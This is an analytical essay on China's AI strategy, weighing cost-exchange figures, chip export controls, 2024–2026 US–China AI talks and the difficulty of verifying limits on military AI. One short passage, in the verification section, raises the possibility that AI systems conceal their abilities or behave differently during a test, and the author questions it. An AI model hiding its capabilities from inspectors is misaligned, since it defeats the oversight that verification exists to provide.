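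The sample exaggerates enthusiasm for military AI, as the Lancaster study partly recognises, because people who write about the subject usually believe in it. The sample also contains no secret documents and ends in 2022. The articles show what a professional community with an interest in the technology recommended, but the leadership could still refuse to fund those recommendations.

### What it would cost China to keep up

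The exhaustion formula multiplies a rival's new spending by the cost-exchange ratio and divides by the responder's GDP. In 2024, American GDP was about $29.2 trillion and Chinese GDP about $18.7 trillion at market exchange rates. Private investment in AI that year was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, according to Stanford University figures quoted by Cai. Stargate's $500 billion over four years would average $125 billion a year. American AI spending has grown since 2024, so the table also includes a much higher figure of $700 billion a year.

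| American spending per year | Share of US GDP | Share of Chinese GDP if China matches it | Share of Chinese GDP if China spends a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $109 billion (private investment, 2024) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| $125 billion (Stargate as announced) | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| $700 billion (test figure) | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

China could afford to match even the test figure. Doing so would cost 3.7% of its GDP, about a third of the 12% that the CIA estimated the Soviet Union spent on its military. To raise China's cost to 12% of GDP, the United States would have to spend about $2.2 trillion a year on AI, nearly 8% of its own GDP.

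China's size helps, but how much depends on which estimate of the Soviet economy is right. At $700 billion a year, the United States would spend 2.4% of its GDP. To match that amount, a Soviet-sized economy would have to spend 4.8% of its GDP if it were half the size of America's, or 14.4% if it were one-sixth the size. China would have to spend 3.7%, which is only moderately better than the first figure but far better than the second. China also bears a lighter burden than the United States, relative to GDP, as long as it spends less than about 64 cents for every American dollar.

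In practice China seems to spend far less. The last column of the table uses Allison's estimate, in Huxiu's translation, that Chinese AI companies invest about a tenth as much as the largest American cloud companies while producing models that perform nearly as well. This is not a true cost-exchange ratio, because a Chinese model does not cancel out an American one the way a decoy defeats an interceptor. A model that is nearly as good may be enough for a hospital or a factory, but it may not be for a general who expects AI to decide the next war. The private investment figures also leave out spending by the Chinese state, which probably pays for a larger share of AI than the American government does.

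### Spending that can pay for itself

A data centre can generate income, unlike a missile in a silo. Suppose China invests 1% of GDP in AI every year, and every 5 units of investment add 1 unit to annual output. After five years, output is 1% higher, enough to cover that year's spending. But AI chips go out of date quickly. If the equipment lasted only five years, the extra output would never rise above 1%, and the investment would only just recover its cost.

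Much therefore depends on how useful AI turns out to be. If ten years of such spending added only 1% to GDP, the figure in the MIT study that Wolfenstein cites, China would lose most of its money. But that estimate predates the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. If the returns are high, an AI race could make both countries richer, unlike a missile race.

The AI race also differs from the Soviet arms race in who pays for it. In *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”*, a column for the Chinese business publication Caixin, Adam Tooze (2026) objects to comparing AI with the nuclear arms race because private companies developed AI from the technology behind search engines and online advertising. The Soviet public paid for the arms race, whereas Stargate's shareholders and lenders will be the first to lose money if it fails. Allison fears, however, that a crash would spread to everyone else.

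### Wide use, cheap models and small data centres

China's behaviour fits the supposed Soviet lesson in several respects. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for "AI Plus", a policy of using AI throughout the economy. According to Cai, they cover science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. They also call for better models, more data, coordinated computing power, open-source development and training. AI Plus is thus meant to spread AI widely, whereas the Soviet Union kept advanced electronics inside the military.

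Many Chinese companies also publish their models so that anyone can download and run them. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that the start-up DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and that it competed with leading American models although it had used a small fraction of the computing power people thought necessary. Allison writes that Chinese models cost about 1% as much to use as American ones and account for nearly two-thirds of the world's AI use, measured by text processed.

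However, models that are cheap for customers can still be expensive for China. Di compares the open models to Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", which meant building strength in poor areas before attacking the centre. He wants the government to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get Chinese AI into as many countries as possible, "even at a loss if necessary". A country afraid of ruinous competition would be unlikely to follow that advice. Supporting foreign customers at a loss would be closer to another Soviet mistake, the costly support of client states.

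China is far behind the United States in computing capacity. Cai cites a US Federal Reserve report of October 2025 that gives the United States about 74% of the world's high-end computing power for AI, China about 14% and the European Union 4.8%. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap between these two sites is wider than the national gap, since China has roughly a fifth of the American total, but neither figure suggests a Soviet-style drive for parity.

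### Restraint or shortage?

A shortage of advanced chips is a simpler explanation for China's small data centres than any lesson from 1991. China has plenty of electricity, but Epoch AI points out that Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and that Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. American export controls bar China from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips. According to Cai, the United States and its allies also control more than 90% of the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment.

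Industrial policy explains much of the rest of China's approach to AI. Huang, who teaches public policy in Shenzhen, argues in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* that China is better at turning inventions into products than at making the original breakthrough. Huang wants the state to create demand for AI applications and avoid pursuing complete self-sufficiency. That would be a good reason for AI Plus regardless of the Soviet example. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise explains the Chinese approach by constraints on industry and Beijing's policy priorities, and describes China as still racing, but towards different goals.

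There is also direct evidence that China wants to keep up. Liu and Widder compared how officials, state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek, and found that neither government gave up on large-scale computing after DeepSeek released R1. *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia in September 2026 that China would "never allow any country" to dominate AI. Gao does not speak for the government.

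Official media also publish criticism of the race. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná describes how American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance, which alarms Washington into imposing more restrictions. This can happen even if neither side wants an arms race. Paraná blames the mutual fear of falling behind and does not accuse Washington of trying to bankrupt China.

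Cases where China had a choice help to distinguish restraint from shortage. In 2025 it could have bought chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules, but Di reports that the government officially rejected them. It preferred to develop a Chinese supply chain, and Di expects this "new-model national mobilisation system" to put China on the offensive in chips within five years. Buying the weaker chips would probably have been the cheaper way to get computing power quickly, so China gave up some speed and money for independence.

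China's policy looks most Soviet in chips. Like Moscow under Western export restrictions, China is paying to develop technology it cannot buy, and across a whole industry. It has important advantages over the Soviet Union, including a huge civilian market for what it makes, so the expense may well pay off. But if China's leaders had mainly wanted to avoid duplicating American technology at great cost, they would have been more hesitant.

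The Soviet collapse may also influence Chinese AI in ways unrelated to spending. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces the Party's approach to AI partly to its belief that society is unstable and needs constant management. After 1989 and the fall of the Soviet Union, Chinese leaders concluded that they had to detect social grievances early. That gives them a reason to want AI for monitoring their population, whatever the United States builds.

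## How the Soviet example is applied to AI agreements with Washington

China and the United States held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. By November 2026 their leaders had agreed to keep talking, to open a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but neither country had accepted a limit on what it may build. People who believe that arms treaties weakened the Soviet Union will expect Beijing to avoid such limits, though China also has reasons for caution unrelated to the Soviet Union.

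### From Geneva to Shenzhen

McGuire, the former American official who blames PLA strategists' reading of Soviet history for Chinese distrust, says that Washington sent technical experts to the Geneva meeting to explain the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University describes the meeting more favorably in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* He writes that the delegations discussed risks, global governance and other matters of mutual concern, and calls the meeting a "cautious but meaningful step". The two governments did not hold a second round for two years.

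In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In May of that year, an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to make such a pledge. Both countries gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to be planning to leave the decision to a machine, and the agreement included no way to check compliance.

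When President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the Chinese announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said its aim was to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a broader agenda.

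During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. According to the White House, the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese state news agency's announcement, *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), kept to "artificial intelligence". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) adds that the two countries promised faster work on military crisis communications.

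The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Such an agreement would go well beyond nuclear weapons. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that does not appear in the Chinese account.

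| Meeting | What Washington wanted | What Beijing wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | To discuss shared technical risks | To discuss chip controls as well as risks | An exchange of views |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | A pledge of human control over nuclear weapons | The same principle | A consensus between the two leaders |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To keep powerful models from non-state actors | A "race to the top" on safety | A government dialogue on AI |
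| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for incidents | AI under human control | The channel, and a round of talks by November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, but no global rules | Coordination on safety, and AI under human control | An understanding on major military operations, according to Bessent |

On 16 November, in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls by restricting advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said after the summit that this remote access had been "curtailed", according to AsiaOne.

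Renting had let Chinese developers use chips they could not import. The dispute over chips remained open after the summit, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

### How a limit on AI could be a trap

People who are suspicious of AI agreements with Washington argue that the country leading in AI would propose limits that stop its rival from catching up. Inspectors would then learn how far behind the rival is and where its equipment comes from. The leader would keep its export controls, which the agreement would not cover, so the rival would fall further behind even if both sides complied.

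The second step depends on the kind of limit. McGuire thinks China is eight months behind the United States and that the hacking capability of AI models doubles every four months, which would make the American models four times as capable. The table starts with the follower at 1 and the leader at 4, and shows where each would be after eight months.

| Arrangement | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
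|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 16 | 4 | 4 times |
| Both stop where they are | 4 | 1 | 4 times |
| Both develop at half speed | 8 | 2 | 4 times |
| Neither may pass the leader's present level | 4 | 4 | None |
| The same ceiling, while export controls halve the follower's speed | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| No limits, while export controls halve the follower's speed | 16 | 2 | 8 times |

A freeze preserves the leader's advantage, much as the 1972 agreement on missiles left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. A common ceiling removes that advantage because the leader has to wait while the follower catches up, so even under export controls the follower does better with a ceiling than in an unlimited race. A Chinese strategist who believed the suspicious argument should therefore reject a freeze but might welcome a ceiling.

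There is no agreed unit for measuring AI capability, so in practice a ceiling would probably apply to computing power. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. A ceiling set at the American level would restrain the United States immediately but might not restrain China for years.

### Who makes this argument in China

Among senior officials, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, comes closest to applying the Soviet example to AI agreements with Washington. On 13 September 2026 he published a signed essay on AI in the magazine *Zhongguo Wangxin*. In the opening, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among the major powers and tells China to rely on itself.

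Chen then lists six risks, which the financial website JRJ (2026) sets out in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*:

- hostile forces using fake videos and automated posts to attack China's political system;
- more powerful cyberattacks, with the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as his examples;
- espionage, and leaks by Chinese users who give sensitive data to foreign AI products;
- technological monopoly;
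- damage to social order from biased or opaque systems;
- a change in the nature of war.

The relevant risk is the fourth, in which Chen accuses unnamed countries of using their lead in AI to hold others back in the name of "national security", through company blacklists, technology controls, control over industry standards and closed models. This accusation includes the last step of the suspicious argument and, in mentioning standards, part of the second. He does not describe safety agreements as a trap, and he does not mention the Soviet Union in his account of the risks. His first fear, that enemies will use new media to undermine belief in the system, is much closer to the Party's explanation of the Soviet collapse than to any theory about arms races or treaties.

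A minister's signed essay is authoritative, but less so than a document the whole leadership has approved. Chen's ministry is also responsible for looking for foreign threats, so one would expect it to report them.

Cai Cuihong, the Fudan professor who described the AI competition as "symbiotic rivalry", says in comments translated by the newsletter that China would not accept risk assessments, technology reviews or compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. But she wants an agreement if its obligations are mutual, cover only serious dangers and leave room for developing countries. Her translated comments do not mention the Soviet Union either.

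One Chinese specialist who does bring up the Soviet Union, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, draws the opposite lesson from it. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she cites the superpowers' hotlines, arms control agreements and confidence-building measures as evidence that bitter rivals can manage shared dangers. She wants China and the United States to begin with narrow projects, such as comparing safety testing methods and rehearsing responses to an AI failure that looks like an attack. She says low trust makes even well-meant proposals look like moves in a competition.

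### "Pace the frontier"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that developers "pace the frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. This looks like the first step of the suspicious argument, since the companies in the lead were suggesting a slower race.

China dismissed the accompanying warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering", according to Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). She notes that Chen's essay never mentions extinction and that its main concern is social stability. Someone who thinks the danger is invented will naturally question the proposal's real purpose, although calling a danger exaggerated is not the same as calling the proposed remedy a trap.

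However, the United States, the leader in AI, has not asked China, the follower, to accept a slowdown. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity. In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

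Washington's narrower aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors could cause more trouble. Terrorists can download the models that Chinese companies publish openly, so a strict rule against spreading dangerous models would affect China's open models more than the American models that companies keep on their own servers. The rule might be justified, since no one can recall an open model once people have copied it. But it would weaken China's best means of winning foreign users, and Cai's warning about open-source models suggests that Chinese specialists are aware of this problem.

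### Why AI weapons are harder to inspect than missiles

In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), published in a Shanghai journal of international affairs, Ding Yi of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University examine how American military AI affects strategic stability between China and the United States. They explain the problem of verification, but they discuss US–Soviet rivalry only to describe the origins of deterrence theory and draw no lesson from the Soviet collapse.

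Nuclear inspectors look for physical objects such as bomb material, test sites and launchers, but military AI consists mostly of software, which can run in an ordinary data centre that also hosts shopping websites. Developers can change the software within days, so an inspection report may soon be out of date. Even with full access to a model, an inspector may not understand what it will do, because its behaviour depends on training data and a huge number of internal settings.

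They also claim that AI systems may conceal their abilities because designers make them "robust", or able to keep working under attack. This is their weakest point, since resisting interference is different from deceiving an inspector. A system could behave differently during a test, but robustness would not be the reason.

Intentions are no easier to judge, since a drone can watch a border or attack across it, and a missile-defence system that uses AI to spot launches can also help a country fire its own missiles before the enemy's arrive. Governments controlled the early development of nuclear weapons, but companies lead in AI and want to sell it widely. An agreement between two governments would therefore have to bind many businesses, and arms control tends to work better with fewer participants.

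To verify the two countries' pledge that a human will make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, inspectors would need to examine the launch procedures and software of the other side's nuclear command, which no nuclear power would allow. Even with such access, Ding and Jiang doubt that human approval guarantees much, because an officer with a few minutes to decide may simply accept the machine's recommendation. They cite Israeli operators of a targeting system called Lavender, who reportedly did little more than approve its choices.

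A limit on computing power would be easier to check, because large data centres are hard to hide and the most advanced chips come from very few factories. Inspectors could count the chips, much as the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile silos in the 1970s, but the count would not show what the chips were being used for.

Such an inspection would carry a particular risk for China. McGuire says that Chinese developers smuggle in restricted American chips through other countries. An inspector counting the chips in a Chinese data centre might find some of them, read their serial numbers and help Washington trace the smugglers. The best case for the suspicious argument is that, as long as export controls continue, even inspectors who measured computing power in good faith would help to enforce them.

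### Build military AI and seek global rules

Ding and Jiang advise China to build up its own military AI, including chips, networks, algorithms, early warning and unmanned weapons. They also advise it to lead the effort to write international rules for such weapons, although the two goals look contradictory.

Ding and Jiang have a military reason for the first. American AI may soon be able to find China's mobile missiles and submarines by combining satellite and drone images with other data, and better missile defence may stop the missiles that survive an attack. China would then find it harder to retaliate, and each side would have more reason to shoot first in a crisis. Better Chinese warning systems could give leaders more time to think. But the same investments would make Chinese forces more effective, and American planners would respond to that, as Ding and Jiang expect China to respond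 to the United States.

The proposed rules would keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, set operating standards for military AI and bar immature technology from the most dangerous uses. Another suggestion is to ask nuclear powers to give up launching on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. The recommendations for the United States and China are strict testing, a crisis hotline and advance notice of sensitive military activities.

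They say openly that one purpose of these rules is to restrain the United States from using AI to seek absolute military superiority, which China could do by taking the lead in international bodies. Some Chinese strategists accuse Washington of using arms control in the same way. The proposals still have value, because human control of nuclear weapons would benefit both countries whoever suggested it.

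### China's preferred institutions

China's official proposals favour broad membership and general principles. In October 2023 China published its Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*; China's Foreign Ministry, 2023), which calls on all countries, especially the major powers, to be cautious with military AI. It says AI suppliers should obey the laws of the countries where they operate, and it opposes using AI to interfere in another country's politics or social system. It also claims that all states have an equal right to develop and use AI, regardless of size or political system. That principle would be hard to reconcile with American export controls or any freeze.

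In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi himself spoke at the conference a year later. A column in *People's Daily* (2026) quotes him as asking how humans should live with machines that have begun to think, and how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions.

Beijing has practical reasons to prefer a large organisation or the United Nations to a treaty with Washington. In a bilateral negotiation China would face a stronger opponent alone. In a larger body it can win support from developing countries that want cheap models and resent restrictions on technology. It can also agree to general principles there, which would not require inspectors.

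China does not regard such rules as a reason to slow down. *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (2025), by Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan, who teach at a school of Marxism in Chengdu, describes China's plan for AI safety. It lists faster development of Chinese AI among the ways China carries out the plan, alongside domestic safety rules and cooperation abroad.

Chinese specialists also value unofficial talks. Tsinghua's security centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds on AI and international security since October 2019, including during the two years when the governments did not meet. The participants have published reports on terminology, which is useful because the two governments do not agree on what to call the technology. Ding and Jiang support such meetings, including some that officials attend in a private capacity.

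Sun wants these experts to tackle questions that are too sensitive for officials. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and suggests dividing the path to a launch into steps and agreeing at which steps AI would be most dangerous. A government can learn from such discussions without admitting anything about its own systems, but the experts cannot commit anyone to act on what they agree.

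### Two American explanations of Beijing's motives

Two American arguments against negotiating AI limits start from almost opposite beliefs about what China wants. McGuire believes that Beijing sees such limits as a form of arms control and will avoid them while it still hopes to catch up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) believe that Beijing is eager for AI arms control. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a research organisation near Washington where Michaela Dodge is a scholar. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies.

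| | McGuire | Dodge and Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| What Beijing wants | To avoid limits and gain access to technology | Limits that it can break and the United States will obey |
| Main evidence | The Geneva talks and China's refusal of nuclear arms control | China's trade record, its proposed AI organisation and Soviet treaty violations |
| Can anyone verify limits on AI? | Not at present | Almost impossible |
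| Purpose of export controls | To bring China to a serious negotiation later | To deny China the technology, with no agreement in view |
| Value of talks | Some, if they cover only safety | A diversion at best |

Dodge and Hochberg give two reasons for China's supposed enthusiasm for a treaty. The first is that American companies would obey it because courts would enforce it, while the Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not obey it. The second is that China is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down. The second reason is consistent with the earlier table, in which a common ceiling helps the follower.

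The claim about cheating is harder to assess. Dodge and Hochberg compare China with Germany after the First World War and with the Soviet Union, but past violations by other governments are poor evidence of Chinese intentions. Their evidence about China comes mostly from trade. The 2023 initiative also sets out principles and no ceiling on computing power or models, so there is little in it to violate. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's AI model Claude largely wrote their section on the current state of AI, which contains much of the case against China's proposals.

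The two explanations concern different limits, which makes them easier to reconcile. Dodge and Hochberg describe China's support for general rules that would mostly constrain others and involve no inspections. McGuire describes its much weaker interest in a binding agreement with Washington that would open its own data centres to inspection. Neither attitude is unique to China, as most governments prefer rules that mainly constrain their rivals.

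Dodge and Hochberg's view of verification is also hard to reconcile with their own recommendation. They say that computing power, models and talent cannot be inspected or capped. But they want strict controls on chips, cloud computing and even chips already in use, which would require tracking where the chips are. They admit that current enforcement has gaps, citing a Singapore case about servers with restricted Nvidia chips and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought such chips through cloud services. If governments could improve on that record enough to make export controls work, they could probably also verify a ceiling on very large data centres.

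### How pressure could confirm the suspicion

McGuire considers three ways to obtain a real agreement. Washington could relax export controls and hope that China behaves well, wait for an AI disaster to frighten both countries into cooperating, or apply "maximum pressure". He prefers pressure, and wants the United States to close the routes by which China still gets computing power, including purchases, rented access, smuggling and production with American equipment. He thinks this could increase the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and that China would then fear American AI enough to value even modest limits on it.

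At McGuire's rate of one doubling every four months, a 24-month lead would make American models 64 times as capable as Chinese ones, up from four times. China would then have much more reason to want an agreement, but the United States would have less reason to accept restrictions on itself, and McGuire does not explain why it would give up part of that lead. The United States might still want China's help against terrorists, but that would require limits on Chinese models more than on American ones.

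McGuire acknowledges that China would have "little leverage" in these negotiations, and he expects China to comply because superior American AI would detect any cheating. China would have no comparable way to check on the United States, whereas the Cold War superpowers could each check on the other by satellite.

From Beijing's point of view, this plan closely follows the suspicious argument. The leader restricts the follower's technology, widens the gap and then offers terms that only the leader can verify. A Chinese official who had never studied the Soviet collapse could read McGuire's article and conclude that an American safety proposal was the last stage of a campaign to keep China behind. Chinese military writers have also advised building up first and negotiating later. If both governments wait until they can negotiate from strength, talks may never begin, because they cannot both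 be ahead.

McGuire can reply that friendlier treatment has also produced little. The events of November 2026 give him some support. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and discussed AI safety only three days after Washington moved to restrict rented chips, so pressure evidently does not stop China from talking. But the meeting produced an unverified principle, so it does not show that pressure would lead to anything more demanding. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expected the new restrictions to test a fragile détente.

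American policy has also been too inconsistent to look much like the long-term strategy that some people see behind every restriction. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the Biden government's rule on worldwide exports of AI chips, saying it would have stifled American innovation. It later allowed China to buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, under licence, and then restricted rented access to better ones. Bessent had publicly disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about chip restrictions before playing down the dispute in November.

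### Other reasons for caution

Being behind the United States gives China an obvious reason to reject a freeze, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States is ahead and also rejects global rules. Catching up would not necessarily make China more willing to accept limits, just as expanding its nuclear arsenal has not.

Chinese officials raise chip controls more directly than any other grievance. Chinese diplomats complained about the controls in Geneva, Chen listed them among his six risks, and they remained in dispute after Shenzhen. This suggests that Washington could get something in return for relaxing them. But McGuire wants to keep them out of any AI dialogue, and Bessent presents competition as separate from the agreement on military AI.

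Washington might also have to offer a lot to get an agreement. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200 chips because it is trying to build its own supply chain, so offering more second-tier chips would probably gain Washington little. Chinese companies that rent better chips abroad clearly want them, but the government seems to care more about independence. Only an offer of the most advanced chips would really test whether chips could secure an agreement, and few American officials would make that offer.

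Secrecy explains a part of China's behaviour that a desire to catch up may not. China has resisted openness about its nuclear forces for decades, including when the United States was friendly, and Sun still considers mutual transparency about strategic weapons difficult to achieve in the near future. A government that wanted only to catch up might welcome inspectors if a treaty gave it enough in return. Secrecy also fits Beijing's preference for principles, incident channels and unofficial talks, none of which requires it to open its weapons or data centres to inspection.

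Both countries have doubts about enforcement. China has seen the United States leave treaties that no longer suited it, and McGuire considers China's own record on arms control poor. Neither has a good way to check what the other's software does. These doubts are the simplest explanation for why every agreement since 2024 has been either a promise to talk or a principle that nobody can verify, since each side could sign those without trusting the other.

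An American offer to relax chip controls in return for inspections of China's largest data centres would help to separate these causes. If Beijing accepted, that would show the controls had been the main obstacle, whereas secrecy or distrust of American promises would better explain a refusal.
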